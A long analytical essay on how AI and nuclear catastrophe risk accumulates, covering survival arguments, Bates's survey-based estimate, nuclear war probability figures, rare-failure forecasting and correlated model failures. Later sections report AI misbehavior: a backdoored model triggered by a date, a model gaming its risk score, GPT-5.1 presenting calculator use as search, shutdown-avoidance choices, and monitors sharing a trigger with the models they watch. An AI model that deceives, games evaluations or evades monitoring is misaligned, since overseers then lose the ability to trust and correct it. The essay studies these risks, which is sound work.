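Survival is evidence that alignment is easy, even though nobody could have observed their own extinction. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, yet has excellent reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, suppose someone alive before the first model gave even odds to alignment being easy or hard. That person is 175 times as likely to be alive after 50 generations if it is easy, so on finding themselves alive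 they should move to odds of 175 to 1 in favor of easy. Rejecting this update requires assuming that the observer was bound to be among the survivors in either case. That assumption is more tempting for asteroid impacts, whose history began long before people existed, than for AI, where the people judging the record were alive when it began.

The objection also applies only to disasters that leave no one alive to observe them. Under the definition of catastrophe used here, humanity could permanently lose control of AI while billions of people remained alive to notice. People would also survive to observe smaller failures, and if alignment is hard, many such failures would probably happen before a fatal one.

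The astrophysicist Richard Gott estimated how much longer something will last from how long it has already lasted. If the present is a random moment in its life, there is a 95 percent chance that the moment falls in the middle 95 percent of that life, which means its remaining life is between 1/39 of its age and 39 times its age. Ord reports that Gott tested this on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his argument appeared in print, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within the predicted range. After 50 generations of AI, the rule gives a range of about one to 1,950 more. Ord points out that such estimates can be well calibrated and still be poor. Guessing that people will live as long again as they already have is too high as often as it is too low, but it gives a ninety-year-old another ninety years. Gott's rule works best for someone who knows nothing else about the subject,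 and people know a good deal about AI, including that its capabilities are rising.

### What if alignment gets harder?

Assuming a constant hazard is convenient but quite possibly wrong, because more capable models may be harder to align and supervise. Ord's analysis covers part of this case. If the true hazard grows as a power of time and only its scale is unknown, the estimated hazard still falls as the record of safe generations lengthens, because the growing evidence that the hazard started low outweighs its rise. For example, if the hazard rises in proportion to the number of generations, the estimate after 50 safe generations is about 4 percent, compared with 2 percent if the hazard is constant.

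If the hazard grows exponentially, the Lindy effect disappears, and the same calculation gives an estimated hazard that levels off near the growth rate. If the true hazard rises by 10 percent with each generation, the estimate settles at about 9 percent per generation, and further successes don't lower it.

A sudden rise is worse for the argument than a steady one. Suppose the easy-or-hard example includes a third possibility, in which alignment is easy for the first 50 generations and hard from then on, perhaps because models become able to deceive the people who test them. This late-hard world has a probability of 10 percent, and the other two have 45 percent each. The late-hard and easy worlds have the same risk for the first 50 generations, so a safe record during that time can't distinguish them. Fifty safe generations actually raise the probability of the late-hard world from 10 to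 18 percent, because they all but rule out the world that was hard from the start. The chance of surviving the next 50 generations is then 78 percent, down from 95 percent without the third possibility. Evidence against the late-hard world would have to come from an understanding of how models work.

### A spread of estimates: Bates's essay

Alex Bates uses uncertainty differently in the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. The essay won a third prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Bates asks how likely an AGI, an AI with human-level general ability, would be to get out of control and permanently disempower humanity if someone built one.

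The essay uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires six things to go wrong in turn. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about the probability of each step. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7 percent. Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six together. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method to explain why humanity has found no alien civilizations. About half of the artificial forecasts put the risk below 3 percent, and about 5 percent put it at 50 percent or more. The geometric mean of their odds, converted back to a probability, was 1.6 percent, which became the essay's headline figure.

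The forecasts cluster at the low end because each is a product of probabilities, so one low estimate makes the result low, and multiplying by a high one cannot raise it. For example, four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent give 1.3 percent, and adding a sixth step at 100 percent does not change the result.

The headline figure of 1.6 percent drew heavy criticism. In the comments on Schukraft's announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that it should have been the ordinary average of the forecasts, 9.7 percent. This is clearly right if the forecasts represent worlds humanity might be in, because the 5 percent of worlds with a risk of at least 50 percent alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, more than the headline figure. Jaime Sevilla defended geometric averaging for combining different people's forecasts, and thought that treating the six steps as independent was a greater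 error. Ted Sanders came to agree that assuming independence was the larger problem.

Suppose one forecaster gives each of six steps a 90 percent probability and another gives each step 20 percent. Multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives totals of 53 percent and almost zero, which average 27 percent. Mixing their answers step by step gives an average of only 2.8 percent, because most of the mixtures contain several of the optimist's 20 percent answers. Bates acknowledges that the mixing method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", and later multiplied each respondent's own six answers together, which gave an average of about 17 percent.

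Correlation makes it more likely that several events all happen. Ignoring it therefore understates the risk in Carlsmith's model, where catastrophe needs all six steps, and overstates the risk across 50 generations, where survival needs all 50 to go well. In Cappelen and colleagues' analysis, destruction requires all four protections to fail. If all four have the same unknown chance of failure, with every value equally likely, the risk of destruction is 20 percent, not the 6.25 percent from multiplying four even chances. Grossi likewise argues that someone with no view either way should put the probability of destruction higher than it first appears, because of how the protections are related.

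Bates also concedes that the model assumes only one AGI is ever built. The spread of the risk estimates matters only when there are several systems, because the probability of catastrophe from a single system depends only on their average. Suppose that Bates's simulated risks applied to each of 20 successive systems and that alignment difficulty stayed the same throughout. Compounding the 9.7 percent average would give a 13 percent chance of survival. The correct figure would be at least 27 percent, because in about half of the simulated worlds the risk per system is below 3 percent, which gives at least a 54 percent chance of surviving all 20.

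## What do estimates of yearly nuclear war risk show?

Writers on nuclear weapons argued that small risks add up long before anyone made the argument about AI. Researchers have since made many estimates of the yearly risk, which can be compared with decades of history. Most of these estimates are for a nuclear attack by one state on another, which might not be a catastrophe in the sense used here. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) argues that nuclear war could kill billions of people but that no credible scenario leads to human extinction.

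### From Snow's certainty to Hellman's coin

Later writers disagree about what the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow said in his famous 1960 warning about nuclear weapons. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), writes that Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, cites the text Snow published in 1961 and reports a more limited claim, that if the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union continued and accelerated, it was a "certainty" that a nuclear bomb would go off "within, at the most, ten years". That forecast is conditional, and one bomb going off is not necessarily a war. Nye also attributes the words "a mathematical certainty" to the 1980s campaigner Helen Caldicott, so they may not be Snow's.

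The predicted nuclear explosion did not happen. A small yearly risk could not have justified the forecast, because being 99 percent sure of an event within ten years requires a risk of about 37 percent each year.

Mueller collects other such predictions. In 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn doubted that the world would reach 2000, or perhaps even 1965, without a cataclysm unless people thought harder about strategy. A scientist quoted in the 1970s expected a nuclear explosion to "kill a lot of people" every four or five years. If such explosions happened once every five years on average, the chance of none between 1974 and 2026 would be about one in 33,000.

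The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, puts the risk much lower, on the order of 1 percent a year. He asks whether the world can rely on nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity", as the former US defense secretary James Schlesinger expected. A very rough estimate is enough to answer that, since the yearly risk Hellman would accept is one in 100 million, comparable to the risk of an asteroid impact that causes extinction. At 1 percent a year, a child born today with a life expectancy of 85 years has about a 57 percent chance of seeing a nuclear war.

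Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means deterrence fails. The coin has so far always landed on tails, for 66 years when Hellman wrote, counting from 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads. That record alone reveals little about how likely heads is. An observer can learn more by also counting near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

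The supersonic airliner Concorde shows why this helps. It had no fatal accidents before July 2000, so anyone who counted only crashes would have thought it safer than any other airliner. That month, a tire burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. The first two steps had happened before. Concorde's tires failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of other airliners' tires, and more than a tenth of those failures pierced a fuel tank. Hellman thinks a proper risk analysis might have grounded the plane before the crash.

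Analysts have to rely on judgment to estimate the probability of steps that have never happened. During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers attacked a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account, the captain ordered the crew to arm it, and another officer talked him out of using it. Hellman considers 25 percent a reasonable estimate of the chance that the crew would have fired. But *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites other accounts in which the submarine never came close to firing. The estimate could therefore be 25 percent or nearly zero, depending on which account is right.

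### How researchers build a yearly figure

The simplest way to estimate the yearly risk is to count the wars in which a state used nuclear weapons. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) starts with one such war in the 74 years since the weapons were invented, which gives about 1.4 percent a year. But the United States was the only nuclear power in 1945, so it had no nuclear retaliation to fear. Excluding that war leaves a count of zero, which doesn't give a usable rate.

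Crises are more common than wars, so a researcher can instead estimate how often crises happen and multiply by the chance that one ends in war. Counting the Cuban missile crisis as the only one of its kind in Hellman's 66 years gives a rate of 1.5 percent a year. President Kennedy put the chance of war during that crisis at between one in three and one in two, which makes the yearly risk 0.5 to 0.8 percent. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at no more than one in 100, which makes the yearly risk at most 0.015 percent. Both men managed the same crisis, yet Kennedy's estimate is 33 to 50 times Bundy's upper limit.

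In *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, Graves (2019) counts two incidents, the Cuban crisis in 1962 and a Soviet false alarm in 1983. Because only one new incident occurred in the 57 years from the Cuban crisis to 2019, Graves estimates that such incidents happen once every 57 years on average. That average is very uncertain because there is so little data, and the 90 percent interval for the true rate runs from one incident in 12 years to one in 1,100 years.

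Graves then assumes that an incident leads to war 44 percent of the time on average, and reports an 11 percent chance of nuclear war over 40 years. The 11 percent looks too low for these assumptions, because multiplying the two averages gives about 0.8 percent a year, or 27 percent over 40 years.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses fault trees to study wars that begin when the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen and adds the probabilities of alternative events. The paper models false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that they occur at random at some average rate.

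In an invented example, a serious false alarm happens every two years, one in ten comes at a time of high tension, and leaders respond to one in fifty of those by launching. The yearly risk is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.1 percent. If each input could be three times too high or too low, the yearly risk could be anything from 0.004 to 2.7 percent. Barrett and colleagues' result has a similarly wide range. Rethink Priorities reports it as a median of 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 7 percent.

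Other estimates come from surveying experts rather than modelling a chain of events. In 2005 the office of US Senator Richard Lugar published a survey that included a question about the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Scouras reports that the 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and that only 18 fell in the most common range, 1 to 9 percent. The median was 20 percent, or 2.2 percent a year. Later surveys produced lower figures. In 2008, experts gave the equivalent of 0.39 percent a year for nuclear wars that kill at least a million people and 0.011 percent a year for human extinction through nuclear war. In a 2015 survey of 50 national security experts, the median estimate for a war between NATO and Russia came to 0.24 percent a year.

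In 2018, a group of forecasters with good track records on other questions, working at the company Good Judgment, gave a 1 percent chance that a state would kill someone in a nuclear attack before 2021, or 0.40 percent a year.

Rethink Priorities combines these sources into its two headline figures, 1.1 percent a year for any nuclear war and 0.38 percent for one between the United States and Russia. It warns that both are "deceptively precise". They match plain averages of the inputs, and the averages depend heavily on one input each:

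- The 0.38 percent is the mean of 0.9 (Barrett and colleagues), 0.24 (the 2015 survey) and 0.01 (a figure derived from the Good Judgment forecasts). More than three quarters of the sum comes from the fault tree, with its 350-fold range. The average is also less than half the fault-tree estimate for accidental war alone, which is only one way such a war could start.
- The 1.1 percent matches the mean of 1.4 (the historical count), 2.2 (Lugar), 0.39 (the 2008 survey) and 0.40 (Good Judgment). Half of the sum comes from the Lugar survey, and the wording of its question also covered attacks by terrorists.

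Estimates rose steeply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* reports that Robert de Neufville, one of Baum's co-authors and a skilled forecaster, estimated that March a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill someone by 1 July. If the risk stayed that high, it would exceed 10 percent a year. By autumn, some commentators were suggesting 10 to 25 percent.

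Baum and colleagues decline to give a probability of nuclear war. They identify 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and compile 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. To calculate a probability from these incidents, they would need to know how close each one came to war, but historians disagree. Some argue that many incidents came very close, and others argue that none has since 1945.

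### What 77 quiet years can test

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, ending the American monopoly. By 2026 the world had gone 77 years without a nuclear war between states. If the yearly risk was 1.1 percent throughout, the chance of avoiding such a war for that long was 0.989⁷⁷, or about 43 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other estimates, with each treated as a constant yearly risk. It includes Carl Lundgren's estimate from *What Are the Odds? Assessing the Probability of a Nuclear War* (2013), as Graves reports it.

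| Estimate | Event | Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 survey | war between NATO and Russia | 0.24 percent | 83 percent |
| Rethink Priorities | war between the US and Russia | 0.38 percent | 75 percent |
| 2008 survey | nuclear wars that kill a million or more | 0.39 percent | 74 percent |
| Barrett and colleagues, median | accidental war between the US and Russia | 0.9 percent | 50 percent |
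| Hellman | failure of deterrence | about 1 percent | 46 percent |
| Rethink Priorities | any nuclear war | 1.1 percent | 43 percent |
| Lundgren | any nuclear war | 1.4 percent | 34 percent |
| Lugar survey | any nuclear attack | 2.2 percent | 18 percent |
| Barrett and colleagues, upper end | accidental war between the US and Russia | 7 percent | 0.4 percent |

The record is strong evidence against only the last of these. By the usual 5 percent standard of statistical significance, 77 years without nuclear war rule out only a constant risk above about 3.8 percent a year. The chance of 77 such years is 93 percent if the risk is 0.1 percent a year, so the record favors that figure over 1.1 percent by only about two to one. It would take about 300 years without nuclear war to favor it by twenty to one.

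Some predictions fail this test. Scouras reports that in 2007 Richard Garwin, a designer of the first hydrogen bomb, put the risk of nuclear terrorism against an American or European city at 20 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of getting through the next 19 years without such an attack would have been 1.4 percent.

The near misses provide more evidence than the number of years without nuclear war. If each of Baum and colleagues' 60 incidents had carried an independent 5 percent chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been about 5 percent. At 1 percent each, it would have been about 55 percent. So the incidents were probably not very dangerous on average, though a few may have been.

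The same near misses can also be evidence that safeguards work. Rethink Priorities describes an early warning system that in 1960 reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty because it had detected the rising moon. Officers recognized the mistake when no other system raised an alarm, and many of the other false alarms ended similarly. The 1961 breakup of a bomber over North Carolina is less reassuring. One of the bombs it dropped completed three of its four arming steps, and according to an official report, a single low-voltage switch prevented a major disaster.

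### If the yearly risk falls

All these calculations assume a constant risk, though nobody thinks it has been constant. Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban Missile Crisis, about a thousandth of the time since 1955, carried more than a tenth of all the risk in that period. Hellman assumes a constant rate for the future only because nobody can predict when the next such month will come.

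*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) covers the case where the yearly probability of war declines. A constant yearly risk makes war eventually certain, but if the risk falls by the same proportion each year, the total risk stays below 100 percent, however high the yearly risk starts. The same applies to hazards across AI generations.

In an example from Garwin that Nye quotes, the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent this year and falls by 20 percent each year, which gives a total risk of about 5 percent over all time. Doubling the first year's risk to 2 percent roughly doubles the total, and so does slowing the decline from 20 percent a year to 10. If the risk starts at 1 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, the total is 63 percent.

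Avenhaus and colleagues' third result is that war is also certain eventually if the percentage by which the risk falls each year itself shrinks at a constant rate. Suppose the risk starts at 1 percent and falls by 20 percent in the first year, 18 percent in the second, 16.2 percent in the third and so on, with each reduction a tenth smaller than the last. The yearly risk never stops falling, which would look like success for decades, but it levels off at about 0.12 percent.

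Nye objects to comparing the risk of war to coin tosses, because human interactions are "more like loaded dice", where one throw can change the odds on the next, as when the high risk of war in 1962 led to a lower risk in 1963. Nye grants that a purely accidental war might fit the coin model, but thinks such wars are rare and might stay limited. Nye's illustration of the coin argument overstates how fast the risk accumulates. A 1 percent chance of war every 40 years adds up to 87 percent after 8,000 years, not the 99 percent in the article, which would take about 18,000 years.

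The objection is a good reason not to assume that today's risk will stay the same. It doesn't undermine multiplying the yearly chances of survival, which doesn't require the years to be independent. It also doesn't show that the risk will fall. Mueller notes that the Soviet Union began an expensive nuclear buildup after the Cuban crisis, so a crisis can also increase later risk. Public attention also faded soon after the crisis. American magazines published over 400 articles a year on nuclear topics from 1961 to 1963, and about 120 in 1967. Nye's point would keep the total risk low only if people kept making choices that reduce the danger and those reductions lasted.

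Nye also doubts that survival requires zero risk. He argues that people today owe future generations roughly equal chances of survival, and that a total risk of 5 percent is one that "we can live moral lives with". But a 5 percent total depends on the steady decline in yearly risk that Garwin describes, and there is little evidence that nuclear risk has declined this way.

### The case against giving a number

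A Brookings commentary rejects the yearly estimates altogether, arguing that nuclear wars are too rare for anyone to infer a frequency from the past. Subjective estimates don't solve the problem, because when two well-informed people disagree, as Kennedy and Bundy did, nobody can settle who is right. Teams of forecasters don't solve it either, because their methods depend on a good estimate of how often similar events happen.

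The Brookings commentary also argues that outside observers' estimates are biased, because leaders make threats in public to gain bargaining power but often calm things down in private. Observers see the threats but not the reassurances, so their estimates rise with each threat, even if it repeats an old one. The commentary recommends that analysts stick to relative claims, such as that the risk is higher than it was yesterday, and study the paths that could lead to war and how to make them less attractive.

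This criticism is strong against figures like the 16.8 percent that one commentator offered in 2022, but less convincing against rough estimates. Hellman needs to know only whether the risk is nearer to one in 100 or one in 100 million, and a wide range can be enough to settle that. Graves replies to a similar critic that refusing to speculate amounts in practice to treating the probability as negligible, which is itself speculation. Relative claims alone also aren't enough to work out how much risk accumulates over a century, and a risk that has fallen could still be far too high.

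### What carries over to AI

Nuclear risk is mostly state risk, meaning that a country that keeps its arsenal faces the danger again every year, even if it builds nothing new. The weapons of 1962 could already destroy cities, so the years since then are a fair sample of the situation the world is still in. AI also carries step risk, which comes from each new development, because each generation of models can do things that earlier ones could not. A year without an AI catastrophe is therefore weaker evidence about the next year than a year without nuclear war is.

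Nuclear weapons have changed too, so the contrast with AI is not absolute. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) wrote about accidental war when new "fast-attack" systems were increasing fears of it. Rethink Priorities notes that American early warning systems have since improved, but that greater reliance on digital technology has made nuclear forces more vulnerable to cyberattack. The number of nuclear-armed states has also grown from two in 1949 to nine. Because these changes came slowly and pushed the risk in both directions, a constant yearly rate is a tolerable simplification for nuclear war. A constant rate is much harder to defend for AI because its capabilities keep rising.

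Hellman's method seems more useful for AI than the nuclear figures are. Like a nuclear war, an AI catastrophe would probably require several things to go wrong in sequence, and developers can record how often the early steps happen, just as an airline can count burst tires. But these records would be hard to interpret, as they are for nuclear analysts, because a model that tries to escape its developers' control and fails is evidence both that models try and that the safeguards hold. The later steps are also harder to estimate than in the nuclear case. Baum and colleagues can hope that their 14 scenarios cover nearly every way a nuclear war could start, whereas a more capable AI model might create a path to catastrophe that no one had listed.

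Deterrence has no close equivalent in AI development. A leader who starts a nuclear war can expect the other side to retaliate, and according to Nye, even the slightest prospect of nuclear war restrained Kennedy. A company that releases a dangerous model would also suffer in any disaster, but it faces no opponent who is certain to strike back, and it earns money in the meantime.

People could also learn from a nuclear war in a way they could not from an AI catastrophe. Nye suggests that a limited accidental war might lead governments to make a larger one less likely. AI developers could not try again after a catastrophe, so they would have to learn only from milder failures.

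Risk is harder to reduce if the technology keeps advancing. Garwin's figure of 5 percent depends on the risk falling by 20 percent a year, and with a stable arsenal, every safety improvement contributes fully to that decline. Suppose each new AI generation would be 25 percent more dangerous than the last under the same safeguards. To lower the hazard by 20 percent per generation, developers would have to improve the safeguards enough each time to make the new generation 36 percent less hazardous than it would be under the old ones.

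## How does risk accumulate while one model is in use?

A model stays in use for months after its release. This exposure is a form of state risk, because a rare failure has more chances to occur the longer people use the model. People send language models billions of queries a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). At that scale, a failure far too rare to appear in testing can still happen in use.

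Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of misbehaving in a particular way in each session, independent of other sessions. The chance that this happens at least once in a billion sessions is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000,000, or about 63 percent. After three billion sessions, it is about 95 percent. A test of a million sessions would have only a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the problem.

If each session has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, the expected number of failures in a billion sessions is one, but the probability of at least one failure is about 63 percent. These two quantities are easy to confuse. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues consider a million daily queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. They use the expected number of harmful answers to approximate the probability of at least one and get 1, when the correct figure is also about 63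 percent.

### Forecasting failures that testing misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for estimating the risk of failures that never occur during testing. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so it might refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then comply. The chance that a prompt produces a given behavior is called its *elicitation probability*. Researchers can often compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful text, so they can measure tiny risks without waiting for a failure.

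Jones and colleagues base their forecast on the most dangerous prompts. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and compare the highest scores with how rare they are. Near the top, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

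Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the highest probability will be about 10⁻² among 10,000 prompts and about 10⁻¹ among 100,000. Over 100,000 prompts in use, a model that looked safe in a test of 1,000 would then face a prompt that elicits the harmful behavior about one time in ten.

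To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent when they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third were too low, which is dangerous because it understates the risk. A simpler method that assumed normally distributed scores forecast too low 72 percent of the time.

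Researchers have forecast the chance that a model will produce at least one harmful output across up to 500,000 queries. Forecasts based on tests of 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The total risk could be high even when no single prompt was very likely to produce a harmful output, because many small chances added up.

In a further experiment, Jones and colleagues studied behavior closer to what worries people about catastrophe. They gave a model up to 90,000 different sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points on questions where no test instructions had made the misaligned choice more likely than not. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice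 answers may reveal little about what it would do with real tools.

### Prompts that the test did not include

The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, and both used prompts from the same source. Real use is far larger and more varied. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured risk as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

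A straight line fitted to the highest test scores describes only the kinds of prompt in the test. If one prompt in a hundred million belongs to a much more dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred. A better forecasting formula can't make up for prompts missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model so that its risk on common prompts predicts its risk on rare ones. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error to about a third. They warn that a model could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by misbehaving later in its reply.

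Even ordinary rewording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to trick the model under test. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. They also put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Only 1.6 percent of the requests produced a harmful answer when the researchers took the model's single most likely answer, but 74 percent produced at least one in 10,000 attempts.

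Angell and colleagues make such estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, measure failure rates for several mixtures of a safe and an unsafe model and extrapolate to the safe one. They suggest that the pattern Jones and colleagues found may reflect variation among prompts more than variation in a model's answers. If so, a forecast made for one group of users might not hold for another.

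OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble real use by replaying old conversations with a new model before release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in predicting how often models would misbehave. These predictions are much more accurate than extrapolations to extremes, but they cover more common failures. The method can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and one just below that limit could still occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages.

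### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Exposure also grows within a session when an agent works alone for hours. The most detailed evidence on this is about ordinary task failure. METR gave AI agents 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning, and estimated how long each would take a human. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 59 minutes.

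Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* explains agents' lower success on longer tasks by a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. If a task is a chain of small steps and failing any step ruins the whole, doubling its length squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on 25 percent of two-hour tasks and 6 percent of four-hour tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this constant-risk model predicts 80 percent success on 19-minute tasks, reasonably close to METR's estimate of 15 minutes. It also predicts 99 percent success only on tasks of about 51 seconds or less.

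Humans succeeded at long tasks more often than you would expect if the hazard rate were constant. They succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half, and more than 20 percent of the time on tasks that took 12 hours. With a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded at about 0.4 percent of the 12-hour tasks. Ord gives this prediction as 6.25 percent, but that is the figure for six-hour tasks.

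Hamilton (2026) reanalyzed METR's data, including newer agents, with a Weibull model, which allows the hazard to rise or fall during a task. A shape parameter of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower value means a falling one. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every agent, mostly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for humans. Ord abandoned the constant hazard because of these results in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). With a shape of 0.6, an agent with a one-hour half-life would succeed on 35 percent of two-hour tasks, compared with 25 percent under a constant hazard, but on 84 percent of six-minute tasks, compared with 93 percent.

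However, the hazard may not actually fall during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't establish that it does, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, if an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of 10 minutes on half the tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest, it succeeds on 75 percent of 10-minute tasks and 62 percent of 20-minute tasks. If the hazard were also the same across tasks, 75 percent success at 10 minutes would imply only 56 percent at 20 minutes, so the hazard appears to fall even though it is constant within each task. The Lindy effect can arise in the same way.

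Repeated attempts at the same task help separate the two explanations because they show how much tasks differ. Using METR's records of such attempts, Zhao found no good evidence that the hazard falls for any agent. In the older of two datasets, the hazard seemed to rise for the five most capable agents. This could happen because errors compound, or because difficulty increases faster than human working time. In the newer dataset, the result depended on how METR had estimated human working times.

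Other work questions whether working time measures accumulated risk. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty barely increases as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes. If the hazard were constant, an agent that succeeds on 95 percent of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 46 percent of thirty-minute ones. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, and explains METR's data about as well as a constant hazard does. Ord's half-life is therefore a useful rule of thumb, but weak evidence for a constant hazard of any kind.

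Task failure rates are weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. An agent that fails a programming task usually just produces a broken program that someone can discard. Failure can even prevent harm, because a misaligned agent would have to carry out a long plan without mistakes. Suppose the chance of failure per hour is constant. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would then complete a harmful ten-hour plan about once in a thousand attempts. If it instead had a 50% chance of completing a ten-hour task, it would complete the plan half the time. Making agents more reliable could therefore increase the risk of catastrophe.

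### When copies fail together

The 63 percent figure depends on sessions being independent, but all copies of a model share the same *weights*, the numbers that determine its behavior. So a flaw in one copy is present in all of them. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83 percent of cases, an agent's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts were independent, this would be expected in about 60 percent of cases.

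Shared triggers are the most worrying case. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Every session before then would look safe, no matter how many sessions people ran, and afterwards all copies could misbehave at once.

Correlation can make failures less frequent but much larger. Suppose that a billion sessions take place in 1,000 batches of a million, and that all the sessions in a batch fail together with a probability of one in a billion. Each session still has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, and the expected number of failures is still one. But the chance of any failure is one in a million, compared with 63 percent if sessions failed independently, and if it happens, a million copies fail together. A million simultaneous failures would be much harder to contain than a few scattered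 ones, so the average failure rate is a poor measure of the danger.

Shared weights also make faults easier to fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 often used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". A developer that finds such a fault in one copy knows to look for it in all of them, and can correct every copy it runs with a single update.

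Fixing a fault quickly can stop its risk from growing with use. Suppose each occurrence of a fault has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe and a one-in-a-hundred chance of alerting the developer, who then fixes it permanently. The chance of a catastrophe before the fix is about 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.01), or one in 10,000, no matter how many sessions people run. Without a fix, the risk over a million occurrences would be 63 percent. This protection depends on the fault causing minor problems first, which might not happen if a trigger affects every copy at once. The fix also doesn't reach copies that other people have downloaded and still run.

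### From misbehavior to catastrophe

Most of the failures in these studies are offensive words, harmful answers or misleading claims about a tool. To cause a catastrophe, a model would usually also have to evade monitoring, gain access to something dangerous and do irreversible damage before people could stop it. If one session in a billion involves serious misbehavior, and one such case in 10,000 leads to catastrophe, a billion sessions a day would carry a risk of catastrophe of about 3.6 percent a year. That estimate depends equally on both rates, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the second.

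Monitoring gives some evidence about the early steps. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that by March 2026, OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and found no case in its highest severity category. Even 30 million independent sessions without such a case would rule out only rates above about one in ten million, so there could still be up to a hundred cases in a billion sessions.

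The later steps may not be independent of the first. Suppose a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, and the monitor misses 1 percent of serious misbehavior in tests. If the two copies fail for unrelated reasons, the developer can reasonably multiply the probability of serious misbehavior by 1 percent to estimate the probability that it occurs undetected. But if the same trigger affects both copies, the monitor could miss every case.

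## Can safety learning outpace rising capability?

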